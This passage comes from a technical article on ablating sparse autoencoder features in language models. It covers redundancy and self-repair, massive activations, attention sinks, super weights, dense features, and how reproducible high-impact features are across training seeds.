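Removing either feature alone doesn't change the loss, but removing both raises it by 2.15 nats, so a zero effect doesn't by itself prove that the model doesn't use a feature. Testing features one at a time can also overstate their combined effect. If the later layers needed both features, removing either one would raise the loss by 2.15 nats, and so would removing both. Adding the separate effects would then give 4.30 nats, twice the real total.

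When a model's prediction is confident, removing a feature that contributes to it may barely change the loss, even if no other feature duplicates that feature. For example, if two tokens would otherwise be equally likely and two features each add 3 to the right token's logit, the loss is 0.002 nats with both features, 0.049 with one and 0.693 with neither. Removing one feature raises the loss by 0.046 nats, while removing both raises it by 0.691, fifteen times as much. The first removal has little effect because the remaining feature keeps the prediction confident.

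Testing every combination of features isn't practical. An SAE with 3,072 features has 4.7 million pairs and far more groups of three or more. Researchers therefore group features by something they share, such as alignment with PC1, as Delisle and Tan did, or a role in the same task.

### Removing the features of a task together

Two experiments with task features seem to give opposite answers. In one of them, the name task from *From Correlation to Cause*, removing fifteen name features together lowered the average logit difference only from 3.71 to 3.33 and accuracy only from 100 to 98.4 percent. The author concludes that the model has redundant ways of solving the task.

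The paper's figures suggest a simpler reason for the small drop. Each feature matters only on prompts where its own name, one of sixteen in the test, is the answer. The paper lists the effect on those prompts for ten features, each tied to a different name. These effects sum to 6.51, so averaging over sixteen equally common names gives a predicted drop of 0.41 in the overall score. Removing the ten features together lowered the score by 0.39. The effects added up, and averaging over all the prompts diluted them, just as rare firing dilutes a feature's effect on the mean loss.

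GPT-2 may still have redundant ways to produce the answer, but the evidence comes from removing one feature at a time. Removing the feature for "Mary" lowered the score by 0.97 on prompts where Mary was the answer, so most of the model's preference for the name remained. Other features may account for the rest, and attention heads after the SAE's layer can also copy the name again from earlier in the sentence.

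Hoang and colleagues found much larger effects in Gemma-2-2B. They looked for features that were active on at least 90 percent of the prompts for a task, and on at least 90 percent of the questions within nearly every group of similar prompts. In one task, each prompt lists labels for groups of trigger words, and the model has to predict the label that fits a new list of words. In a TopK SAE with about 65,000 features, nine features met both criteria for this task. When they removed all nine at the last position of each prompt and kept the SAE error term, accuracy fell from 100 to 18.4 percent.

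They also removed 20 random sets of nine other features with similar firing rates and strengths, and accuracy then averaged 93.6 percent. The same SAE gave these results on all four tasks:

| Task | Features removed | Accuracy after removal (%) | Accuracy with matched controls (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying from a repeated word sequence | 5 | 65.1 | 95.7 |
| Labeling by trigger words | 9 | 18.4 | 93.6 |
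| Applying rules with made-up words | 22 | 47.1 | 95.7 |
| Translating single words | 14 | 72.9 | 98.2 |

The control features were active about as often and as strongly as the task features, yet removing up to 22 of them at once reduced task performance by only 2 to 6 percentage points. A feature can therefore be active often and strongly without being important for a task.

The two studies don't contradict each other. Hoang and colleagues chose features that fire on almost every prompt, so each removal took away nearly the whole set. In the name experiment, most of the removed features had little to do with any given prompt. The studies also used different models and SAEs, and the choice of SAE can matter a lot. When Hoang and colleagues removed 25 features for the labeling task from a ReLU SAE at the same layer of Gemma-2-2B, accuracy fell only to 76.5 percent.

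The large joint effect doesn't establish redundancy either. Removing just one of the nine features might cause most of the damage, or each might be dispensable as long as the others remain. Hoang and colleagues point out that their result doesn't mean every feature in the set is necessary. Distinguishing these possibilities would require removing each feature on its own and comparing the separate effects with the joint one.

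### Repair by later layers

Later layers can undo part of the damage from removing a feature by responding differently once it is gone. Researchers call this self-repair. It differs from redundancy, where another feature already carried the information before the removal.

One reason is that normalization can partly offset the removal of a feature. Before a layer reads the residual stream, the model rescales the vector to a standard size. Suppose the vector is (6, 8), which has length 10, and a larger first number makes the right token more likely. Dividing by the length turns that first number into 0.6. Removing a feature that contributed (3, 2) leaves (3, 6). If the model still divided by 10, the value would fall to 0.3. But the new vector's length is 6.7, so the value falls only to 0.45, about half as large a drop.

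Attention heads that work against the right answer may also offset the removal of a feature. In the name task, *From Correlation to Cause* identifies such a head in layer 10 of GPT-2. The author ran the model on two sentences that differed only in their names and copied this head's output from one run into the other. This moved the score away from the right name by about half of the gap between the two runs. If a head like this lowers the score of whichever name the earlier layers favor, removing a feature that supports that name would also weaken the head's effect, so the score would fall by less than the feature had contributed. The experiment doesn't show whether this happened when the author removed features.

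Researchers can measure self-repair by comparing two drops in the correct token's logit after a feature is removed. The direct effect is the drop when the later layers keep their original outputs and the normalization stays fixed. The total effect is the drop when everything after the removal runs normally. If the direct effect is 1.0 and the total effect is 0.4, self-repair restored 0.6. A ranking by mean loss reflects only the total effect, so it can't distinguish a feature that contributed little from one whose removal the model compensated for.

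Removing a feature can also have little effect because the model has already used the information it carries. Chanin and colleagues could not measure absorption beyond layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B's 26 layers, because by then attention had copied the word's first letter to the position where the model gives its answer. Removing the letter from the word's own position after that had little effect.

### Features tied to a single token

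*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* tests more broadly how the effect of removing features varies with depth. The paper examines 3.9 million features in six models but removes far fewer, and its breakdown of the results by type of word covers 26,594 features. The removal experiments use features whose decoder direction closely matches the model's input vector for one token.

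In 178 of 208 layers, removing these features lowered their token's logit significantly more than removing control features with similar activation did. The table shows results for seven combinations of model and SAE. GemmaScope and LlamaScope are public collections of SAEs, and BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that limits the total number of active features across a batch of tokens. The last column is explained below.

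| Model | SAEs | Layers with a significant fall | Token kept a similar rank (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | GemmaScope | 26 of 26 | 70.6 |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | 68.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | GemmaScope | 42 of 42 | 62.1 |
| Gemma-3-1B | GemmaScope | 9 of 26 | 90.8 |
| Gemma-3-1B | BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | 68.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LlamaScope | 31 of 32 | 97.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | LlamaScope | 28 of 32 | 95.5 |

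These are tests of whole layers, so a significant result doesn't mean every feature in the layer matters. Most individual effects are small. Features for ordinary nouns, which make up about half of the 26,594, lowered their token's logit by an average of 0.063, and only 13 percent of them changed it by more than 0.1. The average drop was 0.220 for function words such as "the" and 0.522 for numbers.

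The effect on the loss is probably even smaller. A "Manhattan" feature fires on the word "Manhattan", and the experiment measures the logit for "Manhattan" as the next token. The word rarely follows itself, so lowering that logit usually doesn't raise the loss and may even reduce it slightly. Even if the same word came next every time, a logit fall of 0.063 would raise the loss by at most 0.063 nats per firing. For a feature that fires once in 10,000 tokens, that would add at most about six millionths of a nat to the mean loss. Changes to other tokens' logits could add to this, but the calculation shows how a statistically clear effect on a logit can be negligible in the mean loss.

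Removing a feature lowered the token's logit much more in late layers than in early ones. With the GemmaScope SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, the average fall was 0.020 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.262 in the last quarter. With the BatchTopK SAEs, it grew from 0.006 to 0.182. Across the Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-3-1B SAEs, early removals caused 4 to 16 times as much total disruption in the layers that followed as late removals did, but little of this reached the token's final logit. The later layers may have compensated for this disruption, or they may have been using the token's identity for something other than predicting the same token again.

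The last column of the table concerns redundancy within the layer. The test converts the residual stream at that layer directly into token scores, as if it were the model's final layer, and compares the rank of the feature's token before and after the removal. The column gives the share of features whose token stayed within twice its old rank, with some allowance for tokens near the top. Because no later layer takes part, self-repair cannot explain a high figure. The paper attributes it to other features that still carry the token, but a feature that contributed little in the first place would give the same result.

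The high figures for LlamaScope may reflect the models as much as the SAEs, since the table includes no LlamaScope SAE for a Gemma model. A comparison within the Gemma models avoids that problem. Across 627 pairs of features matched for the same tokens, removing the BatchTopK features disrupted later layers more than removing their GemmaScope counterparts. The effect of removing a feature for a given token therefore depends partly on which SAE the feature comes from.

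## How can removing one feature break the whole model?

Removing a single feature can break the model only if it damages nearly every prediction. One well-studied way this could happen is through the first token of a text, where many language models keep a few enormous activation values. Attention heads at every later position rely on these values, so an edit at that one token can raise the loss across the whole passage.

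### Massive activations

Researchers call these values massive activations. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, define them loosely as values in the residual stream that exceed 100 in size and are at least roughly 1,000 times the median. For a short sentence in LLaMA2-7B, the residual stream after a middle layer contains about 40,000 numbers, and at most four of them are massive. In one measurement, the largest was 2,622 and the median was 0.2.

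The massive values in LLaMA2-7B always appear in the same two of the vector's 4,096 dimensions. They occur at the first token and at the first period or newline. In GPT-2 and LLaMA2-13B, only the first token has them, while in Mistral-7B they also appear at other punctuation marks and at words such as "and". Their size varies little from text to text. Across 100 sequences, the largest value in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557, with a standard deviation of 141.

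Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced where these values come from. In LLaMA2-7B, the MLP of the second layer writes them in a single step. This MLP multiplies two transformed copies of its input together, so its output in the massive dimensions is roughly

output ≈ λ (s · h)²

where h is the normalized input, s is one particular direction and λ is a very large constant. An input that points twice as far along s produces four times the output. Most tokens hardly point along s at all, so the MLP writes nothing unusual for them. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, describe an even simpler switch. They found that a single number in the MLP's input, always in the same place for a given model, controls whether massive activations appear.

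Almost any token points along s when it comes first. The first token has no earlier tokens to attend to, so an early attention layer applies the same matrix to it in every text, which turns it toward s. Sun, Canziani and colleagues tried every entry in LLaMA2-7B's vocabulary as the first token, and 99.65 percent developed massive activations. The same entries rarely did so at later positions.

The values persist because each layer only adds to the residual stream, and the middle layers add 100 to 1,000 times less in these dimensions. The MLP of the 31st of 32 layers then writes values of the opposite sign, which cancel the massive ones. An SAE at a middle layer therefore has to reconstruct the massive activations at full size, while an SAE at the last layer may have little of them left to reconstruct. Delisle and Tan found a matching pattern in Pythia-1.4B, where PC1 accounted for 93 to 94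 percent of the variance at layers 3 and 12 but only 11 percent at the last layer.

### What normalization does to the rest of the vector

Each attention block and MLP reads a normalized copy of the residual stream. Most current models use a rule called RMSNorm, which rescales a vector h with d dimensions to

√d × h / ‖h‖

where ‖h‖ is the vector's length. The result always has length √d, which is 64 for a model with 4,096 dimensions.

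Suppose the first token's vector has a massive component of 3,000 and, at right angles to it, a remainder of length 50. The figure of 3,000 is realistic, since the two massive values in LLaMA2-7B have a combined length of about 2,970. Normalization shrinks the whole vector from length 3,000.4 to 64, which leaves the massive component at 63.99 and the remainder at only 1.07. The next layer therefore receives almost the same input whatever the first word was.

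If an edit deletes the massive component, normalization stretches the remainder to a length of 64, making it 60 times as large as before. The next layer, which used to receive a constant, now receives a large vector that depends on the first word.

After rescaling, the model multiplies each dimension by a learned weight, which can reduce the effect of the change. If the weights on the remaining dimensions are small, those dimensions contribute little to the next layer even after growing 60-fold. They are still 60 times larger than before the edit, because the edit doesn't change the learned weights.

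Normalization also hides partial deletions. The table shows what the next layer receives when an edit removes only part of the component of 3,000.

| Share removed | Massive component left | Massive component after normalization | Remainder after normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 | 63.99 | 1.07 |
| 50% | 1,500 | 63.96 | 2.13 |
| 90% | 300 | 63.1 | 10.5 |
| 99% | 30 | 32.9 | 54.9 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 64 |

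Removing half of the component changes almost nothing. Even after a 90 percent cut, the massive direction still dominates the input, but the rest of the input has grown tenfold, so some damage is possible. The complete change happens only when an edit removes nearly all of the component.

### Attention sinks

The damage spreads to other positions through attention. At each position, an attention head scores the current token and all earlier ones, turns the scores into weights, and adds a weighted mixture of information from those tokens to the residual stream. The weights always add up to 1, so some tokens must get weight even when none has useful information for that head.

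Models usually solve this by putting most of the weight on a token, called an attention sink, that contributes almost the same thing every time. The first token suits this role because every later position can attend to it and its normalized vector is nearly constant. In LLaMA2-7B, Sun, Chen and colleagues found that attention concentrated on the tokens with massive activations as soon as those activations appeared. These tokens contributed nearly the same value at every position, which worked like a constant added to the output.

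Suppose an attention head can attend to 101 tokens. The first token, the sink, has a score of 8, and the other 100 each have a score of 0. The sink gets e^8/(e^8 + 100), or 97 percent of the weight, and the others share 3 percent. If deleting the massive activation lowers the sink's score to 0, the other tokens together would get 99 percent. The head, which had added almost nothing specific to the passage, would then add an average of the whole passage, about thirty times as strongly as before. The same would happen at every later position and in every head that relied on the sink.

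Training experiments support this account of what massive activations are for. Sun, Chen and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 in which every head had a built-in constant to attend to. It performed as well as an ordinary GPT-2 but developed no massive activations.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues later showed that a model can have attention sinks without massive activations. They trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch and changed one part of the design at a time. In the ordinary model, perplexity was 10.1 and the largest activation was 3,818. When they added a normalization step after each block, the largest activation fell to 520 and perplexity to 9.8, but sinks remained about as common. In another version, the model could reduce each head's output directly, depending on the input. Sinks nearly disappeared, the largest activation was 202 and perplexity was 10.0.

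A language model therefore doesn't need massive activations to predict well. Deleting them from a trained model harms its predictions because the later layers were trained with these values in place.

### Zero against mean replacement

Sun, Chen and colleagues tested this dependence by changing the massive activations at the layer where they first appear, then running the rest of the model. In LLaMA2-13B, setting two of these activations to zero raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 4.88 to 5,729, a rise of 7.1 nats in loss. Accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests fell from 71.9 to 37.5 percent. Setting the same number of ordinary activations to zero did not hurt performance.

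They also replaced the massive activations with their averages over 100 other sequences, and perplexity stayed at 4.88. The model needs a large value in each of these places but not the small differences between texts, so a massive activation can be indispensable while carrying almost no information about the text.

Setting four values to zero in LLaMA2-7B gave infinite perplexity, but we can't tell from this how large the loss became. If the program stored perplexity in float16, for example, any loss above 11.1 nats would have made the perplexity appear infinite.

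### Removing a single weight

Removing a single weight, an even smaller edit, can have a similar effect. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for the individual weights that produce massive activations. In Llama-7B, they found one in the output matrix of an early MLP whose removal raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.67 to 1,211. They call such a weight a super weight. Removing 7,000 other large weights instead, some of them larger, raised perplexity only to 6.08.

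Without the super weight, Llama-7B shifted probability toward common words and punctuation. On the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is", the original model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4 percent. The edited model's first choice was "the", with 9.0 percent. The edited model spread its probability more widely, whereas a mean loss of 18 nats would require it to put high probability on wrong tokens.

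In 2026, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag repeated the test in five other models, at the coordinates that Yu and colleagues had published, and all five models broke down (*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*). The table shows their finite results alongside the earlier ones. The studies may have computed perplexity differently, so comparing the before and after figures within a row is more reliable than comparing rows.

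| Model | Edit | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-13B | Two massive activations set to zero | 4.88 | 5,729 | 7.1 |
| LLaMA2-13B | The same two set to their averages | 4.88 | 4.88 | 0.0 |
| Llama-7B | One super weight removed | 5.67 | 1,211 | 5.4 |
| Llama-7B | 7,000 other large weights removed | 5.67 | 6.08 | 0.07 |
| OLMo-1B | Two super weights removed | 13.09 | 47,951 | 8.2 |
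| OLMo-7B | Two super weights removed | 9.59 | 42,024 | 8.4 |
| Phi-3-mini | Six super weights removed | 9.48 | 3,543 | 5.9 |

For Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, where Subramanian and colleagues removed one and three weights, perplexity became infinite.

They also removed the largest weights from five other models, including Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, and found no effect. They conclude that the phenomenon does not extend to all language models. But they chose these weights by size alone, and Yu and colleagues had already found that size is a poor guide to which weights matter, so these five models may still have super weights elsewhere.

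The shrinking of the massive activation explains only part of the damage from removing a super weight. Yu and colleagues found that removing the weight in Llama-7B shrank the activation by 75 percent. When they restored the activation but left the weight out, average accuracy on seven tests rose from 35 to 50 percent, compared with 70 percent in the original model. The 50 percent average may be too high, because two of the seven scores behind it match the original model's to the second decimal, which could be a copying error.

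Perplexity recovered much less, from 1,211 to 721, or only 0.5 of the 5.4 nats in loss. The super weight also affects the same dimension at every other token, and restoring the massive activation doesn't restore those effects. The LLaMA2-13B experiment is therefore better evidence of what happens when a massive activation disappears, because nothing else in the model changed.

### When an SAE feature could have the same power

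These experiments changed the model's own activations or weights, without using an SAE. Removing one SAE feature would have the same effect only if the feature supplied nearly all of a massive activation and the edit removed that value at the tokens where the model relies on it.

Such a feature would usually have to reconstruct the direction PC1. Delisle and Tan cite Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues (2026), who showed how a few very long vectors can make one direction account for most of the total squared length of a model's activations. In the example from the normalization step, 1.3 percent of tokens have a component of 3,000 along one direction, and everything else at each token has a length of 50. That direction then accounts for 98 percent of the total squared length.

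**To break the model, the removed feature has to carry nearly the whole component.** According to the table of partial deletions, removing a feature that supplies half of the massive activation would barely change what the next layer reads. Keeping the SAE error term would not protect the model from losing the other half too, because Delisle and Tan's SAEs reconstruct PC1 almost exactly and leave very little of it in the error term.

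**The edit has to include the tokens with massive activations.** In many models, these are at the first position. Guo and colleagues never edit that position, so they could not have caused this kind of collapse in a model that has massive activations only there. When Delisle and Tan excluded the first position in Llama-3.1-8B, PC1's share of the variance fell from 97 to 3 percent. In Qwen-2.5-7B it stayed at 99.7 percent, so other positions must also have large values along PC1, and skipping only the first token would not make an edit safe.

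**The replacement value has to be far too small.** Zero is too small, and an average can be almost as bad. Sun, Chen and colleagues averaged each massive activation over the same place in other texts, so the replacement was about as large as the original. Mean ablation of an SAE feature usually averages over all tokens, including those where the feature is inactive. If a feature has an activation of 3,000 on 1.3 percent of tokens and zero elsewhere, its average is 39. Using that average everywhere removes 98.7 percent of the massive component and adds 39 at every other token. This may be why holding PC1 at its average in Qwen raised the loss by 5.9 nats, even though the averages that Sun, Chen and colleagues used did no harm.

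A feature that met these conditions would be an exception to the rule that rare features can't have large effects on the mean loss. It might fire only once in a passage of 128 tokens. If removing it raised the mean loss by 7.1 nats, as in LLaMA2-13B, removing that one firing would add about 900 nats to the loss in total, spread over 127 predictions.

### What SAE features have actually done

No published experiment shows a single SAE feature breaking a model in this way. The features with the largest effects in Delisle and Tan's tests point partly along PC1, so they look like good candidates. But for the top 50 features in each of nine models, Delisle and Tan also removed each feature's contribution in two parts, first only the part along PC1 and then only the part at right angles to it. The table gives the sums of the 50 separate effects for four of these models, in nats.

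| Model | Whole feature removed | Only the PC1 part removed | Only the rest removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4.83 | 0.06 | 4.71 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 5.50 | 0.28 | 5.07 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1.99 | 0.69 | 1.55 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.59 |

Removing the part of a feature that lies along PC1 does little harm. Normalization plausibly explains this, since these SAEs usually split PC1 over many features and each removal takes away only a portion of the massive component. Most of the damage comes from removing the part that lies in other directions, which other features normally cancel. Once the feature is gone, those other features' contributions are left uncancelled.

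The location of the damage in GPT-2 also suggests that the sink survives. Losing the sink should worsen predictions throughout a passage, but removing the top features probably does much of its damage to predictions at the first position.

Some SAEs have a feature that comes closer to carrying PC1 alone. Delisle and Tan call a feature canonical if the squared cosine between its decoder direction and PC1 is at least 0.6, which puts it within about 39 degrees of PC1. They examined ten SAEs, one for each model. Four had one canonical feature, the SAE for Gemma-2-2B had two, and five had none. Removing either Gemma feature alone cannot break the model, because the 50 largest effects in that SAE add up to only 0.79 nats. But PC1 explains 78 percent of the variance in Gemma-2-2B, less than in most of the other models, so Gemma-2-2B is a weak test of the idea.

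A better test would use a model with a very dominant PC1 and an SAE in which one feature carries it. Delisle and Tan came close to building such an SAE by initializing one feature of a GPT-2 SAE exactly along PC1 and then training as usual. Across ten seeds, the median number of features reconstructing PC1 fell from 65 to one. Removing the aligned feature and recording the loss separately at the first token and at later tokens would show directly whether removing an SAE feature can damage the model as much as removing a massive activation.

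### Features that fire on many tokens

A feature could also affect most of a text if it is dense, meaning that it fires on a large share of tokens. By the formula from the discussion of rare firing, effect = f × c, removing a feature that fires on 30 percent of tokens needs to raise the loss by only about 0.3 nats per firing to match the average top-50 feature in GPT-2. To raise the mean loss by 15 nats, removing it would have to add 50 nats per firing.

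Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) showed in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* that dense features in Gemma-2-2B come from the model's activations rather than from a flaw in SAE training. They counted a feature as dense if it fires on more than 10 percent of tokens. They took an SAE at layer 25, removed the directions used by its dense features from the model's activations, and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned almost no dense features. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary features, dense features appeared again.

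Many dense features come in pairs with nearly opposite decoder directions, which point toward opposite ends of the same line. Removing one feature of a pair deletes the signal only for tokens on that feature's side of the line. Some pairs track how far a token is from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text, and others track the first principal component (PC1).

One group affects the predictions mainly through normalization. The matrix that turns the final vector into logits maps some directions to almost zero. A component along one of these directions hardly changes any logit directly, but it makes the vector longer, so normalization shrinks the vector's other components. This can make all the model's predictions less confident.

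Suppose the final vector has length 100, with a component of 60 that has no direct effect on the logits and a component of 80 that they depend on. Removing the first component leaves a length of 80, so normalization makes the second 1.25 times as large as before, and all differences between logits grow by the same factor. If two tokens' logits were 2 apart, they are now 2.5 apart, and the probability of the favored token rises from 0.88 to 0.92.

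Sun, Stolfo and colleagues found a feature that appears to work this way. They removed the information along the decoder directions of several such features at layer 25 and measured the entropy of the model's predictions, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. Feature 14325 had by far the largest effect. Removing its direction, which it shares with an opposite feature, lowered the entropy, making the model more confident.

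They then repeated the removal with RMSNorm's scaling factor frozen at its value from the unedited run, and the entropy changed much less. Freezing the scale would have made little difference if the feature had changed the logits directly, so most of its effect must pass through normalization.

This is good evidence that one direction can change predictions through normalization, but a change in entropy can be much larger than the change in loss. In the two-token example, entropy falls from 0.37 to 0.27 nats. If the favored token is right 88 percent of the time, as the original model predicted, the mean loss rises by only 0.01 nats, because slightly lower loss on the correct predictions offsets most of the added loss on the wrong ones. The experiment on feature 14325 didn't measure loss, so it doesn't show that removing the feature would seriously harm the model.

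## Do the largest effects belong to the model or to one training run?

If a feature reflects something the model computes, a second SAE trained from a different random seed should learn it too. But the features with the largest ablation effects often don't reappear. In five of the ten models that Delisle and Tan studied, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the 50 most important features had no match in an SAE trained from another seed. For 50 features picked at random, the average was 19 to 27.

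### Comparing two training runs

Some disagreement between seeds is normal. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on the same MLP of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order. Only the starting weights differed, yet just 42 percent of the features in one SAE had a counterpart in the other. For SAEs with about 131,000 features on an MLP of Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 percent.

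The features of an SAE have no fixed order, so feature 12 in one may correspond to feature 3,000 in another. Paulo and Belrose paired the features of two SAEs one to one so that the paired directions were as similar as possible overall. They did this once with the decoder directions and once with the encoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings and a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

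A match at a cosine of 0.7 is very unlikely to occur by chance, even though it means an angle of about 46 degrees. In GPT-2's 768 dimensions, the closest of 3,072 random directions to a given feature would typically reach a cosine of only about 0.13.

Even with nine SAEs trained from different seeds, about 35 percent of the features in one SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. The overlap shrank when the SAEs had more features or more active features per token, and it grew with longer training. SAEs trained with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs.

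Unmatched features can still be meaningful. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description could predict well where it fired. Paulo and Belrose conclude that each training run misses some interpretable features.

Delisle and Tan used a simpler rule that ignores the encoder. A feature has a match if any decoder direction in the other SAE has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own, so two features can share a match. When they required one-to-one matches in GPT-2, the result for the top 50 changed by less than 0.3 percentage points.

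### The most important features recur least

The table compares all live features with the 50 that have the largest ablation effects. Each figure is an average over comparisons between one SAE and four others trained from different seeds.

| Model | Variance along PC1 (%) | All live features with a match (%) | Top 50 with a match (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9 | 47.8 | 6.0 |
| GPT-2 | 96.9 | 46.6 | 5.5 |
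| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7 | 66.2 | 39.5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2 | 62.9 | 6.0 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5 | 62.4 | 4.0 |
| Pythia-160M | 93.1 | 49.0 | 13.0 |
| Pythia-70M | 81.9 | 47.0 | 47.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6 | 58.1 | 87.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3 | 58.1 | 92.0 |

The tenth model, Llama-3.1-70B, resembles the smaller Llama, with a match for 56 percent of all features and 38 percent of the top 50.

Important features recur less often than ordinary ones in models where PC1 dominates the variance, but more often in the Gemma models. Across the ten models, the correlation between PC1's share of the variance and the top-50 match rate is −0.93. This suggests that PC1 causes the difference, though ten models from five families can't establish that.

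Low reproducibility is confined to the very top of the importance ranking. In GPT-2, 5.5 percent of the top 50 features and 45.8 percent of the top 150 have a match, so the rate for ranks 51 to 150 must be about 66 percent. For ranks 151 to 300 it is about 74 percent, well above the average for the whole SAE. Across all features, importance and reproducibility are weakly positively correlated in every model. But researchers who select features by importance usually take them from the top.

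### How many features can rebuild one direction

SAE training minimizes squared error, and PC1 holds roughly 70 to 99.9 percent of the variance in these models. An SAE therefore has to rebuild the PC1 part of each activation very accurately. In Delisle and Tan's SAEs, errors along PC1 make up less than 0.3 percent of the total error. Their Qwen SAEs explain 99.96 percent of all variance but leave 33 percent of the variance outside PC1 unexplained.

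Accurate reconstruction doesn't determine which features represent PC1. One feature could point directly along PC1, or several could point partly along it, with the rest of their contributions canceling out. TopK limits how many features are active but doesn't penalize large activations. Both solutions reconstruct PC1 equally well as long as they fit within the limit.

Delisle and Tan prove this with a small construction. Let v be a vector of length 1 along PC1 and u a vector of length 1 at right angles to it. Two features have the decoder directions

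d_1 = cos θ · v + sin θ · u

d_2 = cos θ · v − sin θ · u

The two features rebuild an activation a · v when each has an activation of a / (2 cos θ), which is 288 for a = 100 and θ = 80°. Each feature then contributes 50 along v and 284 along u. The contributions along u have opposite signs and cancel, leaving exactly 100 along v.

| Features removed | Reconstruction along v | Reconstruction along u | Length of the error |
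|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Second only | 50 | 284 | 288 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Removing only one of the two features causes an error vector almost three times as long as removing both does. About 97 percent of the larger error's squared length lies off PC1, in a direction where the original activation had no component.

A second SAE could use another vector, u′, at right angles to both v and u. It would reconstruct the activation just as well, yet each of its directions would have a cosine of 0.03 with each direction in the first SAE, so no feature would have a match. The model determines v and a, but whether an SAE uses u or u′ can depend on the training seed.

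Delisle and Tan call features "tiles" if they are partly aligned with PC1, because together they cover it. A tile's squared cosine with PC1 is at least 0.01 or 0.03, depending on the model, so it lies within about 84 or 80 degrees of PC1. The features in the example are therefore right at the edge of the range. Each SAE has 38 to 106 tiles, about 1 percent of its live features, and at most 2.6 percent of the tiles have a match in a run with another seed. Canonical features, which are much more closely aligned with PC1, recur in every run in the models that have them. Features less aligned with PC1 than tiles recur at the normal rate.

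Tiles also crowd out other features. In GPT-2, about 1.4 percent of tokens have exceptionally long activation vectors. On those tokens, an average of 63 of the 64 active features are at least slightly aligned with PC1, leaving only one to describe anything else about the token. On other tokens, the average is about three.

The proof covers only activations that lie entirely along PC1, but real activations contain much more. In another experiment, Delisle and Tan kept the rest of each SAE and retrained only the group of features most aligned with PC1, from new random starting points. None of the 40 attempts, across eight models, came within 1 percent of the error that the original group reached with the same extra training. The tiles in a finished SAE seem to be adapted to its other features, so they are not freely interchangeable.

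### Testing for cancellation

Most of the damage from removing a top-50 feature comes from the part off PC1. Removing only that part reproduced 88 to 100 percent of the total effect in GPT-2, Pythia-160M, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen, and 71 to 107 percent across all nine models. The figure can exceed 100 percent because the loss is not linear.

Cancellation would explain this, but so would an ordinary feature that barely points along PC1. The two Gemma models, whose top features are mostly ordinary, have ratios of 106 and 107 percent.

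Delisle and Tan therefore measured the cancellation directly. They took a group of features aligned with PC1, added up the squared lengths of their separate contributions off PC1, and divided the sum by the squared length of the combined contribution. This ratio would be 1 if the contributions were at right angles to each other, and it grows as they cancel more. It ranged from 1.9 in Gemma-2-9B to 457 in Qwen, while random groups of the same size gave 0.89 to 0.99. In Qwen, the combined contribution is about 1/21 as long as it would be without cancellation.

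Another test is to remove a whole group of features at once. The parts that cancel each other disappear together, so the remaining damage should come mainly from losing PC1. The groups in the next table consist of features whose alignment with PC1 is more than five times the median, rather than the top 50 by importance, so the totals aren't directly comparable with the individual effects. Effects are in nats per prediction.

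| Model | Features removed | Share of live features (%) | Whole features | PC1 parts only | Other parts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 455 | 15.4 | 2.39 | 0.83 | 1.32 |
| Pythia-70M | 318 | 15.8 | 1.07 | 0.13 | 1.24 |
| Pythia-160M | 486 | 16.0 | 1.20 | 0.22 | 1.04 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 713 | 10.9 | 1.04 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 114 | 1.3 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 935 | 9.5 | 2.63 | 2.15 | 0.56 |
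| Qwen-2.5-7B | 141 | 2.8 | 7.72 | 6.11 | 0.66 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 585 | 7.8 | 0.98 | 0.19 | 0.78 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 352 | 3.7 | 1.19 | 0.35 | 0.83 |

Qwen fits the prediction well, because removing only the PC1 parts raises the loss by 6.1 nats. GPT-2 seems not to fit, but about 13 percent of random directions would pass the cutoff for these groups, so most of the 455 GPT-2 features are probably ordinary ones that have other functions. The groups in Qwen and Pythia-6.9B are much more selective, and their PC1 parts alone reproduce 79 and 72 percent of the effect. Gemma-2-9B also has a fairly small group, but its features hardly cancel.

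The cleanest comparison uses the same 50 features throughout, and it exists only for Qwen.

| How the top 50 Qwen features are removed | Whole features | PC1 parts only | Other parts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time, effects added up | 5.50 | 0.28 | 5.07 |
| All at once | 5.65 | 4.43 | 1.98 |

Removing the 50 whole features one at a time does almost the same total damage as removing them all at once, but the source of the damage shifts, as cancellation predicts. When the features are removed one at a time, nearly all the damage comes from their parts off PC1, which the other features no longer cancel. When all 50 are removed together, most of it comes from losing PC1.

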